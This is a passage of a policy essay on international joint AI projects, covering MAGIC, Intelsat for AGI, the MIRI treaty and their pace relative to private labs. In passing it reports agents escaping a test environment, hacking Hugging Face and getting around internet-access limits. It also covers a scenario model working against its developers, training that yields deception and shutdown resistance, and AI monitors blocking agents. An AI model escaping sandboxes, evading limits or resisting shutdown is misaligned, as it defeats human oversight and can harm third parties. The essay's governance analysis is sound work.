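Neither source gives an example of a private lab that adopted an expensive precaution because a public lab had done so first. A laboratory game provides some evidence that caution can spread between rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance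 of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

In the fullest analysis, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when their rival had just made one. Players whose rivals had played safe were more likely to switch to safe choices. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

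All these findings are exploratory, because the data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. Each player had only one rival, so they could not ignore each other as a leading company could ignore a distant joint project. The experiment is a little encouraging for a careful project near the frontier, but it gives no reason to think that companies would follow a distant one's example.

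It also suggests that members of the joint project may press their lab to skip precautions if they see it falling behind. A project that stays behind on purpose avoids this pressure as long as its members don't change their minds.

Good intentions can make a race worse, too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a developer that expects to handle AI more safely than its rivals has an extra reason to develop it first. If several developers think this, they all race harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A joint project's rivals might therefore think its standards are mistaken and feel no need to copy them.

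### The AI Safety Project

A joint lab that stays out of the race could do safety research instead. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. The project would give them a lot of compute and engineering support. It would also give them access to advanced models through agreements with AI companies. The argument for public money is that everyone benefits from safety research, so individual companies may do too little of it. The project would publish its safety findings. As an incentive to join, its members could share ownership of any commercially valuable discoveries or license them cheaply.

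The access researchers need depends on their work. People who develop tests for dangerous abilities, or who try to get around a model's safeguards, can often work through an API. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace how a model produces its answers, requires the model's weights and design. But it may not require the latest model, according to both *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and Chatham House. Interpretability would therefore suit a project that trains its own models some way behind the frontier, since the project would have full access to them.

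### Do findings from older models carry over?

Neither source offers data showing that interpretability findings from older models apply to newer ones. They might, because developers often build new models with many of the same components and methods as old ones. But Petropoulos and colleagues cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems, so a technique that works well on last year's model might fail on the next one.

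Researchers cannot study some behaviours in a model that lacks the necessary skill. EuroLLM-22B, for example, could only guess at hard science questions, so researchers could not use it to learn whether a model would conceal dangerous scientific knowledge during a test. A team with only Kimi K3 could study how to stop simpler cyberattacks, but not how a model behaves once it can complete the hardest ones.

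For this kind of research, the lag also delays warnings. If a new form of deception first appeared in a frontier model, customers could be using that model for months before a trailing project saw the same behaviour in its own models. The project could still help explain the behaviour and find a remedy, but it would need access to the companies' models to detect it early.

How much research on older models carries over to newer ones probably depends on whether a problem grows gradually. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, thinks that some serious problems have mild early forms. Today's models learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that this training can give a model goals that nobody intended. Those goals may lead to harmless flattery, or to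 deception and resistance to being shut down. If these behaviors have the same cause, researchers can learn about deception from an older model that only flatters its users. But if deception also requires an ability to plan that older models lack, a fix for flattery might not prevent deception.

### Designing AI without goals

LawZero's alternative is a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals. It is trained to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, which removes the incentive to manipulate people. Separate code that people can inspect carries out any actions, and a safety check withholds answers that seem too risky.

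LawZero has published a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to coordinate many dishonest answers, and the training penalises their inaccuracy. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that developers might build around the predictor. It also rests on assumptions that LawZero has proposed to test by experiment.

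LawZero is good evidence that some safety research doesn't need a frontier lab's budget. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it had 15 employees at its launch and had raised $30 million, enough for about 18 months. It has since raised more than $35 million in total, about a thousandth of the cost of the European lab proposed in 2024.

The Scientist AI may need to be much closer to the frontier to do its most important job. LawZero wants it to check the actions that companies' AI agents are about to take and block any whose estimated chance of harm is too high. If it is much weaker than an agent, it might not understand the agent's plan well enough to estimate that chance. Blocking every plan it failed to understand would stop a lot of harmless work and tempt companies to switch it off. A joint project could develop the theory with modest models, but it would eventually have to show that the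 method works on strong ones.

### Trustworthy AI with frontier ambitions

The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed European lab to do safety research and build large models. In the centre's blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues say the lab's mission should be to pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. They would reserve at least a quarter of the lab's compute and staff spending for basic research, because they fear the money would otherwise shift towards quick results. Other programmes would turn the most promising methods into large models, develop applications and design hardware.

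A quarter of the €31.5 billion budget is almost €8 billion, and a quarter of the chips is 100,000, so even the basic-research part of the lab would be far larger than LawZero. The lab would not have to start at the frontier, but the blueprint says its design should let it "one day responsibly push the envelope" with the world's most advanced systems.

So the lab would start far behind and later try to become a leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would do little harm at first and the most harm as it drew level with the best private lab. Its members would need to decide in advance what would justify that risk. National prestige would not, but a method that made models much safer and worked only at the frontier might, especially if private labs had refused to try it.

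### Borrowing the best models

A project that doesn't build frontier models can ask companies for access to theirs, which would let researchers study the strongest systems without adding a competitor. Chatham House thinks an intergovernmental institution might be especially well placed to arrange this, and could compare the safety of several companies' models in ways that no single lab could. Chatham House would like researchers to see training data and design details as well as the finished model.

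The companies have reason to refuse the project access to their models, because researchers with enough access could copy a model's weights, distil it or learn how to build something similar. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that the project could reduce this risk by restricting its membership, dividing up sensitive information and controlling how researchers use each model. The project could also share staff with the companies, so that safety researchers wouldn't have to leave the labs where new systems first appear. But restricting membership would conflict with the paper's goal of having many countries eventually join and trust the results.

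A project that competes with the companies would probably have a harder time getting access. Anthropic has little reason to show its methods to a lab that wants to sell a rival model. Staying behind, or not selling general-purpose models at all, could make the project a more acceptable partner. This is one of the better arguments for a research institute that never tries to catch up.

However, the companies can still change their minds. Chatham House notes that leading labs have promised to open their models to selected safety researchers, but questions how much these promises mean without legal requirements. It contrasts AI with the aerospace industry, where companies must share some safety information. Anthropic voluntarily let METR study unreleased models that no trailing project could have built, but redacted key evidence from the published report. A company's government can also interfere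 with access, as the order against foreign users of Claude Fable 5 showed.

With its own model, the project could continue interpretability work and experiments with new training methods even if it lost access to the strongest systems. Studying that model would be a poor substitute for testing those systems.

### Is a joint lab a distraction?

One critic considers a CERN for AI a distraction. The critic argues that safety depends mainly on political will and enforcement, which more research won't supply, so a European lab two or three generations behind the companies would change little. The critic wants governments to agree first on "red lines" (limits that no developer may cross) and then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

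The critic argues that international agreements are often made before their specifics are worked out. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came before the detailed controls of the Montreal Protocol, and the EU passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold. Red lines already have some support from companies and governments.

The argument is strong against a lab that would respond to the race only by joining it late, but weaker against safety research. If "two or three generations" means only eight months, a lab that far behind could still do much of the interpretability work described above. An institute that borrows models wouldn't have to catch up.

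Governments can also pursue both research and inspection. Belfield's summary for the Future of Life Institute presents an inspection agency and a CERN for AI as "two reinforcing institutions". The critic could answer that ministers have limited time and money, so it still matters which comes first. This objection seems right for a €30 billion lab but less so for an institute the size of LawZero.

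Inspection also has problems. An article in Lawfare examines how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and argues that plans for an AI agency must account for the difficulties those bodies faced. Brundage concludes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

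An AI agency would also need technical tools that are still under development. A ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, for instance, requires a test that a developer can't easily cheat. Inspectors would need ways to check what chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. Petropoulos and colleagues propose research on tamper-resistant hardware for this purpose. A joint project could work on this hardware without a frontier model, but to check the tests it would need access to the strongest models it could get.

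## Does a legal monopoly make slowness acceptable?

If a joint project trails private companies, those companies decide how fast AI advances, however careful the project is. A legal monopoly would take that decision away from them by making the project the only body allowed to develop AI above a set level. The project could then move as slowly as its safety research required, provided the law bound every developer in the world. If the law left out even one capable developer, the project would have to stay ahead of that developer.

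### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the purest version of a legal monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from developing it.

The moratorium would cover training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute). Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block runs above the limit and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

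That limit is strict enough that the Swiss universities could not have trained Apertus-70B legally. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the model needed about 6 × 10^24 operations. EuroLLM-22B needed about half the limit and would have been legal, as would narrow systems for jobs such as medical imaging and fraud detection.

Under the monopoly, MAGIC's pace would depend on evidence about safety. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. It would stop building and wait for a breakthrough if it couldn't prove a model safe. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that the compute limit would let the consortium study how to control powerful AI without getting drawn into a race, because nobody else could compete.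 Nobody knows how long the wait might last, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence so far for the safer designs they have in mind.

MAGIC's security would resemble a nuclear weapons laboratory's. Its computers would have no internet connection, each scientist would see only part of the work, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

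Any country could join the moratorium and share the benefits, but only a vetted group would do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe, and members would share the profits.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They say only that it could grow out of national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers draft treaty text that borrows from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Neither paper gives a reason to expect the United States or China to sign. This is a large gap in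 an argument for slowness, because MAGIC can wait for proof only while the moratorium holds.

### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies less on the joint project. In its first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These laws would, for instance, ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licenses for large models. In the next phase, international institutions would stop rivalry between states from undoing these measures. One would be GUARD, a joint research project comparable to MAGIC. Humanity would lay the scientific foundations for very powerful AI under human control only in the last phase.

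With two decades available, GUARD would have no reason to hurry. One commenter on the plan suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions to become more productive and win over the industry. That would bring back some of the pressure that the ban is supposed to remove, because shareholders would want new products soon even if GUARD had no rivals.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wants a monopoly that moves faster than private companies would. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up and owned a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use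 AGI mostly for commerce rather than science or war.

The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a developer in a member country could exceed 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, only if the project approved and inspectors checked that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

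It would then pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants the project to be decisively ahead of its competitors so that it can slow down at the most dangerous moments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and says he would "gladly trade" an earlier arrival for more control over when development stops and starts.

His reason is that time becomes more valuable later. Once AI systems can do research themselves, they could do far more safety work than human researchers do today, so a three-month halt at that point might achieve more than a one-year delay would now. This assumes the project could trust such systems, or at least control them. MacAskill thinks it could if they were only about as capable as people.

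MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion, and he doubts that governments would agree to it. On the much slower trend in the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, a leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030 and one ten times larger about $380 billion, which is still most of Leicht's budget for a whole middle-power project.

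How long a lead would this money buy? Suppose the project and an outsider start with equally good methods, but the project's run is larger. The outsider draws level once better methods and bigger budgets have made up the difference:

lead in years = log(how many times larger the run is) / log(outsider's yearly growth)

Growth here means growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If each year methods improve threefold and the outsider's spending grows 2.4-fold, its effective compute grows 7.2-fold.

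| Outsider's position | Lead from a run 3 times larger | Lead from a run 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 7 months | 14 months |
| Export controls hold its compute constant | 12 months | 25 months |

These rough estimates do not account for cheaper chips. They suggest that a training run ten times as large would give the project a lead of about a year over an outsider that could still buy chips, and that export controls could help as much as a much larger budget.

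MacAskill has since become less sure that such a project is desirable. He says in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he now thinks it more likely that AI-driven software progress will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend. Either would make a lead less useful, because the project would face fewer dangerous moments in which to use it.

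### Spending a lead

Suppose the project is 12 months ahead of the nearest outsider when its tests reveal a serious problem, and it halts for three months to fix it. If the outsider advances at the same rate as before, the project still has a nine-month lead when it restarts. In general,

lead left = original lead − length of halt × outsider's speed

where a speed of 1 is the outsider's earlier pace.

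| What the outsider does | Lead left after a three-month halt, in months of progress at the old pace | How much longer the halt could last before the outsider draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 9 | 9 months |
| Works half as fast again | 7.5 | 5 months |
| Doubles its pace | 6 | 3 months |
| Steals a model four months behind the project's best on the first day | 1 | 1 month |
| Steals the project's best model on the first day | none: it is 3 months ahead | none |

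The last two rows assume that the thief has enough chips to keep improving the stolen model at its old pace. An outsider that doubles its pace closes more of the gap during the halt and then needs less time to close the rest.

A project that pauses loses part of its lead and has to work faster than the outsider between pauses to regain it. To halt for three months every year and stay 12 months ahead, it would have to fit a year's progress into the other nine months, which means working a third faster than the outsider.

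The project also has to be hard to steal from. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea unworkable. MacAskill proposes encrypting the finished model and dividing the key among the nine founding members, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock it. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and encryption can't protect what its researchers know.

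Whoever controls the project must also be willing to give up some of its lead by slowing down. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority, but MacAskill's list of these includes when to deploy a model and which company to hire, not whether to halt training. American officials could therefore refuse to halt training if they cared more about staying ahead of China.

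The other founders would have two ways to influence the project. Members would need a supermajority to adopt its rules on scaling up models, and those rules could require a halt whenever a model failed certain tests. Every founder would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept those switches, and suggests that each country could instead own a share of the chips and have the power to destroy them. That power would protect a founder against an American takeover, but it would be poorly suited to securing three more months of testing.

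### What pace does each situation demand?

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI recommend opposite speeds largely because they make different assumptions about AI development outside the project. The right pace also changes between when governments propose a monopoly and when the ban takes effect.

| Situation | Who could overtake the project | Pace the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| The ban covers everyone | Developers working legally below the limit | As slow as safety requires, if governments keep lowering the limit |
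| A capable state stays out | That state's best laboratory | Faster than that laboratory on average, including any halts |
| The ban has not taken effect | Every private lab | Parity, unless the project will take over the leaders' models |

**A monopoly that covers everyone** comes closest to making pace irrelevant. The project might still lose its lead to developers who obey the law. If methods improve threefold a year, a legal run will match one that used 20 times as much compute in less than three years. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time to prevent this. To keep capability constant for five years, governments would have to cut it about 240-fold, from 10^24 FLOP to roughly 4 × 10^21. Each cut would outlaw training that had been legal the year before, and smaller runs are easier to hide. (How quickly members could detect a secret programme, and how long it would need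 to catch up, are problems of enforcement.)

Members' patience also limits how slow the project can be. They would have given up their own frontier labs in return for shared benefits, and a government that waits ten years for those benefits may start to regret the deal. MAGIC's plan to begin with scientific tools helps, because members could get something useful while the general-purpose work made no progress.

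**If a capable state stays out**, the project competes with that state instead of with private companies. If the project took over the American companies' lead and then stopped to wait for proof of safety, as MAGIC would, Chinese labs that kept up their old pace would catch up in about seven months. That is their average lag according to Epoch AI, and it would take them only four months if the halt began when the gap was narrow. They might slow down without American models to learn from, but they would have little reason to stop.

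MacAskill's design fits this situation better, because it builds up a lead before using it. Outside countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, while those that refuse would lose all AI-related trade with members. MacAskill also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Still, a government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power may not trust a promise from the countries that control it, particularly if one of them holds 52% of the votes.

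The project has no monopoly before the ban takes effect. Companies that expect a ban have a reason to finish their largest training runs first. If governments announced it a year ahead, the frontier could rise by another 15 to 29 points on Epoch's index. A new laboratory that began two years behind would then need two years, at the old pace, to match what the companies had already built. If the treaty collapsed during that time, the companies would resume development ahead of the laboratory.

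The project could avoid this by taking over what the companies have. But according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, merging frontier labs would be much harder than creating a new institution, and even Mistral, which is well behind the leaders, would resist. MacAskill's contracts might work better than a merger, since the companies would keep their staff and get paid for larger runs than they could afford alone. Under MAGIC, national moratoria would end the race in the main countries before the project exists. The project would then not need a fast start, but only if those countries act at about the same time.

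A middle-power project could also help bring about a monopoly. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, and lists several threats they could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines or starting a rival AGI programme. The threat of a rival programme works only if the programme might succeed, so speed would help a joint project used this way. But he thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because he asks so little of the United States.

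### Concentrated power

A monopoly concentrates power in whoever controls it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single country that signed the agreement. MacAskill lists this as one of his main hesitations.

A long lead makes the problem worse. At the pace of progress METR has measured, the AI of a project a year ahead could handle tasks about seven times as long as anyone else's could. The project's members might use that lead for three months of testing or to dictate terms to everyone else. Outsiders can't tell in advance which they will choose, and a rival that fears being dictated to has a reason to steal the model or attack the data centres.

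MacAskill replies that the main alternative, a project run by the United States alone, would concentrate power even more. In his design, to deploy a model the Americans would need roughly another 15% of the votes and the agreement of six founders. He also expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks, because each member would fear losing power to the others. This is a good answer to someone who expects a national project, but a weaker one to someone who prefers several competing companies under regulation, because a monopoly would concentrate power more than those companies would. Half the data centres would also be on American soil, where soldiers could seize them regardless of the treaty.

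How much this matters depends on what the first AGI can do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possibility in which very little happens, because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The monopoly would then have less power to abuse, but there would also have been less reason to create it.

### Delayed benefits and hidden mistakes

A monopoly can also delay useful technology. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising research could make it inefficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety itself. They suggest MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They also want to leave most current AI development alone.

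This reply works for narrow tools, but not for general-purpose models above the limit. A few years' delay might do little harm to a school, but it would do much more to patients whose illness a more capable system could help to cure. MacAskill's project would reduce this harm by reaching AGI sooner, but it would also bring AGI's dangers sooner.

Competitors also find one another's mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own AI models, got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. If MAGIC had built Fable 5, the law would have kept Amazon from developing a comparable model, and secrecy rules might have kept its researchers from testing Fable 5 at all. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under the US government's direct control and warns that, without enough caution and security, it could damage national security more than the present arrangement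 does.

Separate laboratories inside the monopoly could do some of this work. If, for illustration, each team had a 70% chance of finding a given flaw, four independent teams would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But laboratories that share an employer, a training method and a set of tests are likely to miss the same things. The project could also invite outside testers and reward them for exposing its flaws, though MAGIC would have to relax its secrecy. A slow project at least has time to do this, whereas a company about to lose its lead may not.

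### Is an exempt project any safer?

A limit on training makes sense only if nobody knows how to build AI safely above it. An AI system that escapes its developers' control is equally dangerous whether a company or a treaty organisation built it, so exempting the joint project seems unjustified. If the limit is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will ask why they can't cross it themselves. If it is higher, the joint project can't be sure of crossing it safely either. An exemption also makes the ban harder to defend in public, because a ban that applies to everyone is a simpler rule.

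Advocates of MAGIC can answer that who builds an AI system affects how carefully they build it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with no rivals would choose complete safety. MAGIC would also stop whenever it couldn't prove that an AI system was safe. But Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a developer knows how to make its AI safe and only has to decide whether to take the time. A monopoly gives researchers time to look for a solution, but that time doesn't help if they wrongly believe they have already found one.

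An exemption can have limits. Under the tiered system in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, only a joint laboratory would be allowed to develop AI with very high risks, and nobody, including the laboratory, would be allowed to develop AI with extreme risks. Someone would have to set the boundary between very high and extreme risk, probably before anyone had built a system near it.

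Governments could also delay the exemption. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses a global project as one condition under which states might relax an existing agreement, while everyone else remained under the original limits. The project would begin only after a period in which nobody built more powerful systems. By then researchers might know more about what to test for, but governments would first have to accept a halt that also bound their own laboratory.

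## What pace would a joint project need under a pause or an agreed slowdown?

If governments agreed to halt or slow frontier AI development, a joint project would no longer have to keep up with private labs running at full speed. The pace it needed would depend on whom the agreement bound. The agreement could stop everyone, including the project, or it could exempt the project. It could also let all private labs continue at the same reduced pace.

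| Agreement | What a joint project would do | Why its speed might still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for everyone | Safety research, testing, narrow tools, adapting existing models | The halt may not last |
| Halt with an exempt project | Develop frontier AI alone | A developer outside the halt could overtake it |
| Shared speed limit | Build models within the limit, or test other developers' models | A slow developer may stay behind, and a slow tester holds everyone up |

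### A halt for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto. The treaty's rules depend on how much compute a training run uses:

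| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, using only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's, so EuroLLM-22B would again have been legal. But the EU-funded team would have had to show its code and data to the coalition's staff and wait for inspectors from both superpowers to sign off at the computing centre.

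The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train. Without that ban, the compute limits would soon stop working. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then in about four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP will match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10^22 FLOP in a week.

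Much of what governments want from a joint project would therefore be illegal. The Centre for Future Generations' search for neglected ways to build AI would probably break the research ban. Project Tapestry's work on training one model across several countries might break it too, because the draft restricts methods that could let developers train powerful AI outside monitored data centres.

The project could still build systems for particular jobs, such as medical diagnosis. It could also adapt existing models, within limits. For Apertus-70B, the cap on further training is less than 2% of the compute used to train the original model. The coalition's technical body could permit larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless the United States or China objected. That body would also lead research on monitoring how data centres use their chips, which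 a joint project could help with.

Scher and colleagues mention joint development of stronger AI only when discussing how the restrictions might end. A globally monitored project that "proceeds with due caution" is one possible condition for lifting them, along with a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt because an international body would know no better than a company how to align very advanced AI.

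Under this treaty, the project could stop advancing its capabilities but would still need to make progress on safety research. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades and think five years might be too short. They also admit it could fail, for example if a member ran a secret programme. In Gan's main example, the two countries could sustain a pause for only about 19 months. A project that spent the first two years of a halt hiring staff might have produced no safety research by the time the halt ended.

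### Pause now or later?

MacAskill would rather save the pauses for later, when AI systems can do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy or good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Developers also can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

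This disagreement matters for pace, because MacAskill's project needs a lead so that it can slow down. Under the MIRI draft, nobody needs a lead, but everyone gives up the more capable models they could have used in the meantime, and the United States gives up its advantage over China.

A halt also has to cover the joint project's founders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That developer could be a well-funded middle-power lab. The two superpowers would then see even a slow project that Europe had built for its own independence as the main gap in their agreement.

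### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

MAGIC is one joint project that a halt would exempt. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, describes a less orderly version. The scenario illustrates how a merger might work but isn't evidence that one would.

The scenario has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers at a fictional American company called OpenBrain find signs that their best model is working against them. The US government shuts down the most advanced work at the trailing American companies and moves most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain abandons the suspect model and rebuilds from an older one, with systems whose reasoning people can read.

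The merger makes the slowdown possible. By the formula used earlier for MacAskill's project, 2.5 times as much compute gives a lead of between five and six months over an outsider whose spending keeps growing. But a Chinese lab is close behind throughout, so OpenBrain can't stop for long. The merged project is also purely American, so middle powers have no share in it, and the scenario offers them no model for a joint project of their own.

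### A shared speed limit

Under a speed limit, private labs would still improve their models, but more slowly. Whether a joint project could catch up would depend on how governments wrote the rule. For example, a project that started 30 index points behind and could gain 15 points a year would catch up only if the rule held private labs to gains of less than 15 points a year.

If the rule sets one ceiling for everyone, starting at today's frontier and rising by 5 points a year, the project gains 10 points a year on the ceiling and reaches parity after three years. If the rule allows each developer to gain at most 5 points a year, the project stays 30 points behind for as long as the rule lasts and would need six years to reach today's frontier.

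Latecomers would therefore want a common ceiling, while the leading companies and their governments would prefer individual limits that preserved their lead. A real rule would probably limit compute or require approval for each step, since nobody can train a model to reach an exact index score. A ceiling would also make it safer for the project to catch up, because a lab already at the ceiling can't win the race Armstrong and colleagues describe by neglecting safety unless it breaks the rule.

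The project could also test other developers' models. If labs had to wait for its decision before training anything stronger, the pace of testing would limit how fast the whole industry could advance. Careful testing that took twice as long as planned would make the frontier safer for a while, but the companies would soon ask their governments to find a faster tester.

### The companies slowed themselves

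In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried mainly that AI would soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,293 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, when Financial Express reported on it in *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

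The letter's signatories wanted governments to have the option of buying time later, but did not ask for a pause or for slower work on today's models, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains. They said competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the idea works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

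Amodei went further in September. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" set out three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. That step was the easiest of the three because a company can let in evaluators without slowing down.

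Some companies had already slowed parts of their work after accidents. In July, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

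So companies can stop training when they want to. But they chose what to stop and when to restart, and their rivals kept going. Between September and November, Anthropic replaced OpenAI at the top of Epoch's index. That is only one case, but it fits the signatories' argument that one company's pause mostly helps its competitors.

These pauses would do little for a joint project trying to catch up. At 15 points a year, even a two-week halt at every leading lab would gain the project about half a point, which is too little to detect with the index.

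### Governments have not agreed on a limit

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the office of Finland's president. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

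An institution like that could one day administer a speed limit on AI development, but the call doesn't propose one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as "just a call to action", though perhaps a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate.

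Neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Washington and Beijing have rejected calls to slow AI for safety, the Albanian-language news site Mesazhi reports in *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. Talks between the two countries have dealt with incidents and testing.

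The main follow-up came in Paris on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration. Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed in September, joined this time. So did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. It sets no rules for when they must use them and no limit on the pace of development.

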